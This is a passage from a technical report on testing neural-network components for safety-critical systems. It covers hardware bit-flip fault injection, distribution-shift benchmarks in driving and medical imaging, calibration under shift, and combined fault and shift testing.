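The rule has exceptions that depend on the stored value. In a smaller version of the U-Net, some γ factors lay between 2 and 3. Their top exponent bit was already 1, so flipping it made them tiny, and flips in the lower exponent bits did more damage. Flipping a middle exponent bit raised one bias from about 0.1 to 1.7, enough to change the winning class for some pixels.

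### What one flip does to an object detector

Qutub and colleagues tested three detectors on everyday photographs (COCO) and driving scenes (KITTI and Lyft), using 1,000 images from each collection. They injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the activations of the convolutional layers and, separately, into the weights. All numbers were 32-bit floating point.

By the IVMOD metric, flips in activations silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. The averages below cover only the corrupted images. Each cell gives the figure for activations first, then the figure for weights.

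| Detector and images | False objects added | True detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% |

A single bit flip could add well over 100 false objects to an image. For some bit positions, the network lost about 90% of its true detections on average.

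Flips in weights corrupted more images than flips in activations, but activation flips usually removed more objects from the images they corrupted. More false objects did not always cover more of the image. Weight flips added an average of 59 false objects on KITTI, covering 81% of the image, and 198 on COCO, covering 40%.

In the corrupted COCO images, YOLOv3's average confidence rose from about 0.5 to 0.99 or more, so a stricter confidence threshold would not remove most of these objects.

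To test permanent faults, the team held single exponent bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed a 126-frame driving sequence. After rescaling the results to all 32 bits, they found that 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of activation faults produced false objects that persisted from frame to frame. Among faults in the top exponent bit of a weight, 96% did so. Since that bit is one of 32, and 96% divided by 32 is 3%, it accounts for nearly all the persistent false objects from weight faults.

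### Number formats

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the expected error instead of measuring it. They assume that every stored bit flips independently with probability *p*. For a sum of inputs *x* multiplied by *B*-bit integer weights *w*, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σx² + p² × (Σx(1 + 2w))²

When *p* is small, the first term dominates. Flipping bit *k* changes a weight by 2^k, and the squares of these changes over all *B* bits sum to (4^B − 1)/3, which is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights.

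The paper concludes that lower precision makes a network more resilient, but the formula measures errors in integer steps. To cover the same range as an 8-bit weight, a 4-bit weight needs steps 16 times as large, which multiplies its squared error by 256. The 4-bit figure of 85 then becomes 85 × 256 = 21,760, almost the same as for 8 bits. The formula does show that the range limits the size of integer errors. In a floating-point number, flipping exponent bit *j* (counting from 0) multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^j), which is 2^128 for the top bit.

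The experiments are consistent with this. The team tested small networks on tasks such as recognising digits and spoken keywords, with about 100 trials at each error rate *p*. Networks with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights fell to chance accuracy at around *p* = 10^(−5), while networks whose weights were only −1 or +1 stayed usable up to about 10^(−3). The standard digit network has about 203,000 weights, or 6.5 million bits when stored as 32-bit values, so *p* = 10^(−5) means about 65 flips, of which on average only two hit a top exponent bit.

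Networks made of lookup tables were more robust still, because flipping one bit in a table with *K* binary inputs changes the output for only one of the 2^K input patterns. Accuracy fell by 2% when a tenth of all bits flipped. However, nobody has yet replaced a large vision network entirely with lookup tables.

#### Vulnerable values in an 8-bit network

An 8-bit network usually also stores values in other formats. Each layer has a scale, often a floating-point number, that converts its 8-bit integers back to real values. In a layer with 10,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset make up only 0.05% of the stored bits, but a bit flip in either affects every weight in the layer.

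Biases are a more common weak point. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues converted their U-Net to integers, they stored the weights in 8 bits and the biases in 32. Bit flips in the weights had little effect outside the first layer, but flips in the upper 16 bits of a bias often changed the output. A fault-injection campaign that tests only the weights would miss this.

#### When faults are not independent

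Bacellar and colleagues describe their model as a first approximation, best suited to isolated memory errors. A failed memory line or a burst of errors can corrupt many neighbouring values at once. If 100 weights each add an error of size *d* with a random sign, the total is typically about 10*d*, because most of the errors cancel. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 100*d*, and the squared error is 100 times larger than with random signs.

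The floating-point calculation also leaves out NaN and infinity, the values that made γ so sensitive in the U-Net. The formulas are therefore unreliable for the regular patterns of corrupted values that permanent faults cause on a GPU.

### Larger, smaller and deeper networks

Studies seem to disagree on whether larger networks are more robust. Hong and colleagues doubled the width of a digit classifier and found that the share of vulnerable weights stayed at 50%. Bacellar and colleagues found that wider networks did worse. At *p* = 10^(−5), a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy on digits, while one with 64 units was barely affected.

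The difference comes largely from the number of faults. Hong and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, whereas a fixed error rate per bit produces more flips in a larger network. At that rate, the wide network gets about eight flips in top exponent bits per run, and the narrow one gets about one every two runs. Bacellar and colleagues also argue that errors build up faster when a unit sums more inputs, but their test does not separate this effect from that of the larger number of flips.

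Pruning, which removes the least useful parts of a network, raises the same issue. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of the U-Net's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. Each bit flip then did more damage on average, because it was less likely to hit a parameter that didn't matter. But the pruned network also occupies a hundredth of the memory, so it has fewer bits that can flip.

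The paper assumes 20 FIT per megabit and concludes that the unpruned 8-bit network would suffer five flips an hour, which is a million times too high. The network takes up about 250 megabits, so its rate is 5,000 FIT, or one flip in 200,000 hours. The pruned network's rate is 50 FIT, so pruning increases the hourly failure rate only if it makes each flip more than 100 times as likely to cause a failure.

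Depth can amplify errors or suppress them. Bacellar and colleagues model a network in which every layer adds a squared error ν and multiplies the error it receives by λ². After *L* layers, the total is

ν × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(L − 1)))

If λ² is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2ν. If λ² is 2, it reaches 1,023ν after ten layers.

Real networks are less uniform, so an evaluator cannot rank their layers by depth alone. In the 32-bit U-Net, weight faults did more damage in the first half of the network than in the second, partly because shortcut connections carry early errors directly to the later layers. Faults in the deepest layers had little effect because the weights there were tiny, except when a bit flip in γ produced NaN.

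### Faults inside an accelerator

Tyagi and colleagues injected faults into a circuit-level simulation of Arm's Ethos-U55 chip, whereas the studies above corrupt numbers in the network. They ran two image classifiers and a speech recogniser on four versions of the chip, with 32 to 256 multiply-and-add units, and injected more than two million faults per network.

They compared the results with a target derived from the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D. The smallest version would take up 12% of the area of a typical driving chip, so its share of the limit is 1.2 FIT. At 0.3 milliseconds per inference (one run of the network), the chip completes 12 million inferences an hour. The target is therefore

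1.2 × 10^(−9) / (12 × 10^6) = 10^(−16) silent failures per inference

The figure for the largest version is 2.3 × 10^(−16). All four versions missed their targets, even though the count left out crashes. The speech recogniser had the highest failure rate and the smaller image classifier the lowest. The calculation assumes that the chip runs continuously, so an evaluator should redo it with the detector's real inference time and frame rate.

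Knowing which blocks caused the failures is more useful to a designer than knowing the total. A block's area is a poor guide to its risk. The most vulnerable block was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data reach the multipliers. The block that applies activation functions is almost the same size but caused far fewer failures, partly because those functions mask errors.

Tyagi and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the chip's memory, so their results do not cover flips in stored weights. The U-Net study covers only faults in stored parameters. A car needs both kinds of test unless its memory has that protection.

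### Convolutional networks and transformers

Transformers, the other main type of vision network, use attention, which lets each part of the image draw on information from all the others. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four transformers with two convolutional networks called ResNets. All six used 8-bit integers and classified the same 10,000 images while the team flipped random bits in the results of additions and multiplications.

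ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at an error rate of about 3 × 10^(−10) per bit, and two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT, began to lose it at about 9 × 10^(−10). The transformers also degraded more gradually. The threefold difference in error rate is encouraging, but it comes from image classifiers and may not hold for detectors.

The feed-forward blocks, which do much of the computation, were the most fragile part of the transformers. The attention blocks were much less vulnerable, which Xue and colleagues attribute mainly to softmax, a function in the attention step that limits values to between 0 and 1.

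Language models are also transformers. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, tested six of them, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100. They flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions use, and ran each model 4,000 times in the main experiment. A run counted as silent data corruption (SDC) if even one token (a word or part of a word) differed from the fault-free output.

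One fault led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If the eight faults acted independently, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, or 85.9%. The faults therefore seem to act almost independently.

Crashes and silent errors had different causes:

- **Bit position.** Flipping the top exponent bit caused SDC in up to about 24% of runs, compared with around 1% or less for most other bits tested. Crashes were spread much more evenly, at roughly 10% to 33% for every bit.
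- **Instruction type.** Integer instructions mostly led to crashes, because GPUs use them to calculate memory addresses. Floating-point instructions caused 59% of the SDCs.
- **Part of the model.** Once an error had reached a component's output, it was most likely to change the text if that component was the final layer, which chooses the next token. In one small model, this happened more than 18% of the time, compared with about 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward blocks and generally under 2% for normalisation.

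The last result is compatible with Xue and colleagues' finding that feed-forward blocks are the most fragile, because the two studies measured different things. Xue and colleagues measured how much accuracy returned when they shielded a component from faults, so components that do more computation scored higher. Chai and colleagues counted only errors that had already reached a component's output. The first measure helps decide which components to protect, and the second shows how dangerous an error is once it appears.

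The evidence on model size is inconsistent. Larger models had fewer failures overall than smaller ones of the same family, but the larger GPT-2 had more vulnerable layers, and on several tasks the larger models lost accuracy faster.

### Faults that an attacker chooses

To study what an attacker could do, Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer, in which a program reads rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring row. Their study is often cited as showing how fragile neural networks are. In most of the 19 image classifiers they tested, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable, and every network had at least one bit whose flip cut its accuracy by more than 90%.

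The success rate of a bit-flip attack on VGG16, a large image classifier, depends on how much control the attacker has over which bit flips, so it is not a failure rate. An attacker who knows the network and controls the location of the flip can succeed every time. One who can hit the top exponent bit of a random weight succeeds 42.1% of the time. If only top exponent bits matter, a flip in a random bit of a 32-bit weight succeeds about 42.1% / 32 = 1.3% of the time.

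Tyagi and colleagues' formula for the failure rate shows why the distinction matters. They multiply the probability *P* that each possible fault occurs by the probability *S* that it causes a failure, then add the results:

failure rate ≈ P₁S₁ + P₂S₂ + … + P_N S_N

Cosmic rays strike bits regardless of how much damage a flip would do, so a dangerous bit contributes to the failure rate only in proportion to its small *P*. An attacker chooses the bit with the largest *S* and makes its *P* as close to 1 as possible. The result is the worst case, which belongs in a security assessment but does not measure how often a car will fail by accident.

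Targeted bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that disabled an 8-bit ResNet-18 by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits. Random flips would almost never produce that combination.

### Why the published percentages differ

The results range from about half of all weights to one failure in 10^16 inferences, mainly because the studies measure different things.

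| Study | Injected fault | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The most damaging bit of a 32-bit weight | The network loses more than a tenth of its accuracy | 40–50% of weights in most networks |
| Qutub and colleagues | A random bit of a 32-bit weight | The number of missed or false objects in an image changes | 1.5–4.2% of images |
| Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues | The top exponent bit of a last-layer bias | A pixel changes class | 34% of pixels |
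| Chai and colleagues | A random bit in a GPU register | Any token changes, or the program crashes | 21.7% of runs |
| Tyagi and colleagues | A random bit in the chip's circuits | The top label changes, or the speech transcript gets worse | At least 10^(−16) per inference |

Some of the figures are closer after conversion. Dividing Hong and colleagues' 40% to 50% by 32 gives 1.3% to 1.6% for a random bit, close to the lower end of Qutub and colleagues' range. Hong and colleagues' figure should be lower, because a network can gain a false object in one image without losing a tenth of its accuracy. The language models' 21.7% consists mostly of crashes, which cannot occur when a tool changes only the weights.

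Tyagi and colleagues' figure is so small because it includes the probability that a fault occurs, whereas the other four results apply only once a fault has occurred. To compare it with them, an evaluator first has to divide it by the probability of a fault during one inference.

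## Testing a component on changed data before deployment

Fault injection tests only the effects of hardware faults. To test the pedestrian detector on changed data, the evaluator needs labelled images that differ from the training set in known ways.

### The procedure

1. List the plausible changes. The evaluator goes through the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car has to work, and notes how images could differ from the training set. The list covers weather, light, places, road users (umbrellas, rain capes, electric scooters) and the camera itself (dirt, or a replacement from another supplier). It should extend slightly beyond the domain, because light snow can turn heavy while the car is on the road.
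2. Build or collect data for each change, along with a normal set from the same places and the same camera. Without the normal set, nobody can tell whether snow or an unfamiliar city caused a loss.
3. Fix the severity levels in units that somebody can measure on the road, such as metres of visibility or the share of the lens under mud. This has to happen before the first run, or the team may drift towards levels that the detector passes.
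4. Freeze the weights and the confidence threshold, run the detector, and count missed and invented objects separately for each subgroup, such as pedestrians within 30 metres at night.
5. Compare each subgroup's result, including its uncertainty, with the target for that condition.

The last step needs far more data than most teams have. For the earlier target of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters in light snow, the bound used for rare hardware failures (4.6/n at 99% confidence) requires about 46,000 independent encounters without a miss. Thirty frames of the same person count as one encounter. Public test sets often contain only a few hundred pedestrians per condition, which can be enough to show that a detector fails this target but is too few to show that it meets it.

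### Three sources of test images

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption: a program alters labelled images | Cheap, with exact severity and the same scene before and after | Changes only what the program covers |
| Held-out data: the team keeps whole periods, places or devices out of training | Contains real changes, including ones nobody listed | Several things change at once, and rare conditions yield few images |
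| Simulation: a graphics engine renders the scene | Produces rare and dangerous scenes with perfect labels | Rendered images differ from real ones even in good weather |

Synthetic fog can follow physics. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a dataset called Foggy Cityscapes, whose makers added fog to clear street scenes with Koschmieder's model. The model mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

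foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−3d/V)

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 41% of their contrast when visibility is 100 metres, and 17% when it is 50 metres. Severity can therefore be stated as visibility in metres, which weather stations also report. However, the formula leaves out water on the lens and other drivers switching on their lights.

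Medical tests can also describe changes to the data in units used in the field. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests a lung nodule detector on CT scans with 25% and 50% less radiation and with slices 3 mm thick. A hospital can look up these settings on its own scanner.

Held-out data can come from a later year, another city or another device. The driving dataset *ACDC* (2021) contains the same scenes in both normal and adverse conditions. Each adverse recording has only one condition (fog, night, rain or snow) and includes only the intense parts. Testers can therefore use it to isolate the effect of heavy rain, but not to measure how performance falls as drizzle becomes a downpour. Real datasets can also be very small, such as Foggy Driving, which has 101 images.

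Simulation can produce a low sun or a half-hidden pedestrian on demand, as in Yang and Wang's 200 drives. Testers can check the simulation by rendering copies of real dry scenes and comparing what the detector misses in each version. If the results already differ in dry weather, the simulated snow results are weak evidence of how the detector will perform in real snow. How much the results differ depends on the network. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large general-purpose vision network, reports that its predecessor DINOv2 can help a depth estimator apply what it learns from synthetic images to real ones, while some other networks cannot.

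### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Most synthetic tests descend from ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs first released in 2018. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe the final version. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption:

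- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. (Bit errors can cause impulse noise, so one hardware fault is already on the list.)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 test sets. To allow for some corruptions being harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. For corruption *c*, with error rates *E* for the network and *A* for AlexNet at severities 1 to 5, the corruption error is

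CE_c = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 65, 75 and 90%. The corruption error for fog is 170/340, or 50%.

A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. If the clean error rates in the invented example are 15% for the network and 45% for AlexNet, the relative error for fog is (170 − 75)/(340 − 225), or 83%. The network makes half as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet does, but fog reduces its accuracy by nearly as much.

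Real networks showed the same pattern. ResNet-50 had 55% of AlexNet's error rate on clean images but an mCE of 76.7%, so its lead was smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

The mCE is useful for ranking networks, but an evaluator cannot compare it with a failure target because it averages errors under mild and severe corruption and expresses the result as a fraction of an obsolete network's errors.

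### How current models fare

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly. *DINOv3* reports an error of 19.6 for its own network, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, which was trained on images paired with text.

Some of this progress may reflect networks having seen similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that networks now learn from billions of web images, which include blur, noise and compression artefacts. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

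They also found that one large network, which averaged 57% accuracy over the six distortions, averaged 88% after further training on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on clean images stayed above 99%. Training on the test corruptions can therefore raise a network's score by 30 points without making it any better at handling unexpected ones, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage the practice.

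Even so, Li and colleagues found that the best networks now match or beat the best human observers on these distortions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. The six large models they tested, from OpenAI and Meta, were generally not robust to everyday edits such as compression and changes in brightness. Their metrics measure how far an edit moves the model's internal description of an image, which can shift without changing the label, but they also found losses of accuracy.

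*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the mCE to 49 types of corruption for models that combine images and text. It uses the mCE only to rank models and recommends judging deployment risk by the worst-case drop and the rate of severe failures. Evaluators of safety-critical components should do the same.

### Measured losses in driving

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without any adaptation, on real fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC. The results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five, are given as average precision in percent.

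| Condition | Images | All classes | Car | Bus | Truck | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,563 | 68.2 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| Fog | 490 | 68.8 | 82.6 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 57.3 |
| Rain | 1,661 | 51.7 | 78.4 | 29.9 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
| Snow | 496 | 51.6 | 83.5 | 26.0 | 39.2 | 57.5 |
| Night | 487 | 31.7 | 65.2 | 13.9 | 5.7 | 41.8 |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, which lost between 50% and 63% of their average precision. YOLO11m found 55% of pedestrians on clear days but only 36% at night. Its performance on trucks also dropped sharply at night, but this result is less certain because the night images contain only 22 trucks, of which it found five.

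The evidence does not support attributing the losses to weather and light alone, as Mahin and colleagues do, because BDD100K comes from American roads and ACDC from Swiss ones, with different cameras. The detectors scored higher on buses in fog than on clear days, probably because of easier scenes or chance (there were 23 buses). Testing the detectors on ACDC's normal-condition images would separate the effect of weather from that of place and camera.

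The ranking of detectors also depends on the measure. In bad weather, Faster R-CNN, an older design, kept 80% of its clear-day precision on average, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m still had the higher precision in bad weather, at 51% against 45%. A detector that loses little precision can still be inadequate for protecting pedestrians if its precision was low to begin with, so the evaluator should compare absolute results with the target.

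### Measured losses in medical imaging

*How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods for judging the severity of liver scarring from MRI scans. The methods were trained on data from patients at two hospitals. The team tested them on 120 other patients from the same scanners and on 70 from a hospital and scanner that were not in the training data.

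The table shows how well they recognised cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, in contrast-enhanced scans. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cirrhosis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method or reader | Familiar scanners | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on familiar scanners | 86.2 | 49.4 |
| Median of the nine methods | 78.3 | 61.1 |
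| Random forest on hand-designed features | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 73.6 | 63.9 |
| Radiologist with 8 years' experience | 81.8 | 66.7 |

The median across the nine methods is a better guide than the top method's fall from 86.2 to 49.4. The method that ranks first among nine has probably had some luck, which will not carry over to the next hospital. The 49.4 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 64, because the test included only 70 patients.

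The radiologists also did worse at the new hospital, so some of its cases may have been harder. To check, the team reweighted the patients without cirrhosis on the familiar scanners to match the new hospital's mix of milder stages. Across the nine methods and two baseline networks, the median loss was 19.6 points. The mix of stages accounted for about 6 points, leaving about 14 for the scanner, the protocol and other differences. For eight of the 11, however, this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

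Differences in labelling can also look like a loss of performance. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using scans from four centres and outlines by seven people. Labelling accounted for most of the loss when the person drawing the outlines changed, while image acquisition accounted for most of it when the centre changed. The same problem could arise with the car if labellers in a new city class scooter riders differently.

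Smaller losses are more typical. In a review of 78 studies, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points at outside centres. Only 27 of the studies included tests at an outside centre.

The AUC ignores the decision threshold, so it can miss the most dangerous kind of performance loss. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), metrics that depend on a threshold fell much more than the AUC when networks moved between X-ray collections. One network, the best on its home collection, had a sensitivity of 0.001 on another, so it flagged about one sick patient in a thousand. A network can still rank patients fairly well when nearly all the sick patients' scores are below the threshold.

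### Does robustness to artificial corruption carry over?

If synthetic corruptions reliably predicted how networks perform under real ones, evaluators could skip most of the expensive data collection. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, argue that they largely do. The study compared the scores of networks that label every pixel of a street scene on ImageNet-C's 15 synthetic corruptions, at severity 3, and on ACDC's real images. The correlation across networks was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

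The results for single conditions are much less even:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern that doesn't depend on distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it was unlikely to predict performance at night, when Mahin and colleagues measured the largest losses.

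An evaluator mainly needs to know how often a component will fail in real conditions, and even a high correlation would not establish that. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in synthetic snow could miss a different share in real snow. The correlation would show only that networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, which could be largely because good networks do well on most tests.

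Other evidence suggests that even the ranking of models can change from one test set to another. *DINOv3* reports that DINOv2 handles ImageNet-C's corruptions better than SigLIP 2 (24.1 against 30.0, where lower is better). But on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, SigLIP 2 classifies 78.6% of images correctly and DINOv2 66.4%.

The mismatch arises because synthetic snow leaves out other changes that come with real snow. A program that adds snow to a July photograph leaves people in summer clothes. In real snow, people wear hoods, blocked pavements force them into the road, snow hides the kerb, and the camera changes its exposure. The evaluator can use synthetic corruption to search widely for weak spots and to compare versions of the same detector, but should base any claim about snow on images of real snow.

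### When confidence scores stop meaning what they did

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a score near 0.8, about 80% should contain the reported object. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by score, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the boxes:

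ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the following invented example, the detector returns the same 1,000 scores in dry weather and in snow.

| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct when dry | Correct in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 56% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 74% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 94% | 75% |

The ECE in dry weather is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01. In snow it is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.193. The share of mistakes among the most confident boxes rises from 6% in dry weather to 25% in snow, but the scores don't show this increase.

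Mahin and colleagues measured the ECE of their detectors. It rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR, a transformer. For YOLO11m it fell slightly at night, from 0.021 to 0.014, but YOLO11m also missed many more pedestrians then. The ECE doesn't reflect these misses because it uses only the confidence scores of the boxes that a detector reports.

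The ECE can also be low because it includes thousands of boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of which are wrong, as expected from their scores. The evaluator should therefore calculate the ECE only for boxes that score above the threshold the braking software uses, and report missed objects alongside it.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real changes in the data, including new scanners and hospitals. They warn that the ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable for small test sets. They also report the Brier score, which needs no bins and is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels.

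Their results give another reason to distrust purely synthetic tests. Energy-based calibration, a correction method, had performed best on artificial corruptions. On real changes, it did no better than temperature scaling when both could use the same extra images. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant. The extra images were photographs of textures unrelated to the task. Adding about one for every ten ordinary calibration images improved calibration on changed data, but often made it worse on familiar data.

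Temperature scaling does not change a classifier's top label, but it can move the pedestrian detector's scores across a fixed threshold, adding or removing boxes. Any recalibration must therefore come before the final test.

### Mistakes that make a component look safer than it is

The most common test uses a random split of the data into training and test sets. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces long runs of nearly identical images. If a random fifth of the frames go into the test set, 96% of them will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the test mostly measures how well the component has memorised its training data. Keeping all the frames from each drive in the same set prevents this, and splitting by city or month also tests how the component performs when conditions change.

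Hospitals leave similar traces in their scans. Suppose 80% of the scans from one hospital show disease and only 20% of those from another, with equal numbers from each. A network that only recognises the scanner can reach 80% accuracy on a random split, but it will be useless at a third hospital. Standardising the images may not help. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, cites evidence that patterns specific to a dataset can remain after consistent preprocessing.

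Test data can also leak into training before the dataset is split. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns against normalising images or selecting features on the full dataset for this reason. Public datasets can overlap too. The lung nodule detector in *Beyond Benchmarks* was trained on LUNA16 and tested on 21 cases from LIDC-IDRI, the collection from which LUNA16 was drawn, so anyone copying the design has to check that no patient appears in both sets.

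Averages can hide a condition in which the component fails. Mahin and colleagues summarise robustness as the average score in the four adverse conditions divided by the clear-day score. For YOLO11m this gives 0.75, although the detector kept only 46% of its precision at night, and 9% for trucks at night. The average also gives fog and night equal weight, whatever the car's operational profile. Reporting the worst subgroup's score and object count beside the average avoids both problems.

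Finally, a severity level may not match any real operating condition. Agnihotri and colleagues chose severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for such networks, so their choice wasn't based on real weather. An engineer can't tell from a pass at fog severity 3 whether the car may drive when visibility is 80 metres. If the only available corruption has no physical unit, the evaluator can photograph test dummies in real fog of known visibility and find the severity at which the detector misses about as many dummies as it does in the real fog. If no severity matches, that corruption is unsuitable for setting a driving limit.

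## Testing hardware faults and changed data together

The fault-injection campaigns described so far used ordinary images, and the tests in fog, snow and new hospitals ran on fault-free hardware. A car can face both problems at once. If a bit flips in a stored weight and the car then drives into snow, the detector processes snowy images with a damaged network until the software reloads the weights.

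Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that testing input changes alone can give a false sense of a network's overall robustness. They analyse the worst combination of input and weight changes within set limits. This bounds the damage but does not show how often accidental faults would cause it, which an evaluator of such faults needs to know.

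### Four test conditions instead of two

A factorial test runs the component under every combination of the two disturbances. Here is an invented example, showing accuracy:

| | Healthy hardware | Injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 95% | 94% |
| Changed data | 85% | 81% |

Separate tests fill in every cell except the last. They show that the fault costs 1 point and the shift costs 10, so an evaluator who adds the losses expects 84% with both. The actual result is 81%. The difference is called the interaction:

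interaction = loss from both − loss from fault alone − loss from shift alone = 14 − 1 − 10 = 3 points

The fault causes a loss of 1 point on familiar data and 4 points on changed data. The interaction is positive when the two disturbances together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, and negative when they cause a smaller one.

How much this matters depends on how often the changed conditions occur. If the changed data represent snow and the car spends 1% of its hours in snow, the average performance drop from the fault rises only from 1 point to 1.03. If they represent night and a third of the driving is at night, it doubles to 2 points.

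The size of the interaction also depends on whether the fault's effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the example, the fault raises the error rate from 5% to 6% on familiar data and from 15% to 19% on changed data. The differences are 1 and 4 points, but the ratios are 1.2 and 1.27, which show almost no interaction. Differences are more useful for safety because they correspond to numbers of extra mistakes, but reporting all four accuracies lets readers calculate both measures.

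An estimate of an interaction is imprecise because it combines the uncertainty of four results. With 1,000 different images in each cell, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 3.8 points, which is larger than the interaction. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 14,800 images per cell.

Testing the same images with and without the fault greatly reduces the uncertainty, because only images whose result changes then contribute to it. If the fault spoils the result on 1.5% of the familiar images and corrects it on 0.5%, and spoils it on 5% of the changed images and corrects it on 1%, about 3,000 images of each kind are enough. The evaluator should also inject the same faults into both sets, and use many faults, because results under the same fault are not independent.

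### Why a small error can do more harm on changed data

The margin is the gap between a classifier's top two scores. Suppose "pedestrian" scores 6.0 and "background" scores 4.0, a margin of 2. An error that lowers the first score by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.7 shrinks the margin by 1.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. On a snowy image with a margin of 1.2, the same error changes the answer to "background". For the car's detector, the margin is the distance between a box's score and the confidence threshold.

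Hardware faults may do more harm when the data have changed, because small errors matter more when margins are narrow, and changed data often narrow them. In support of the first point, Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that about half of their injected faults changed the label of images with a very small margin, compared with less than 5% on average.

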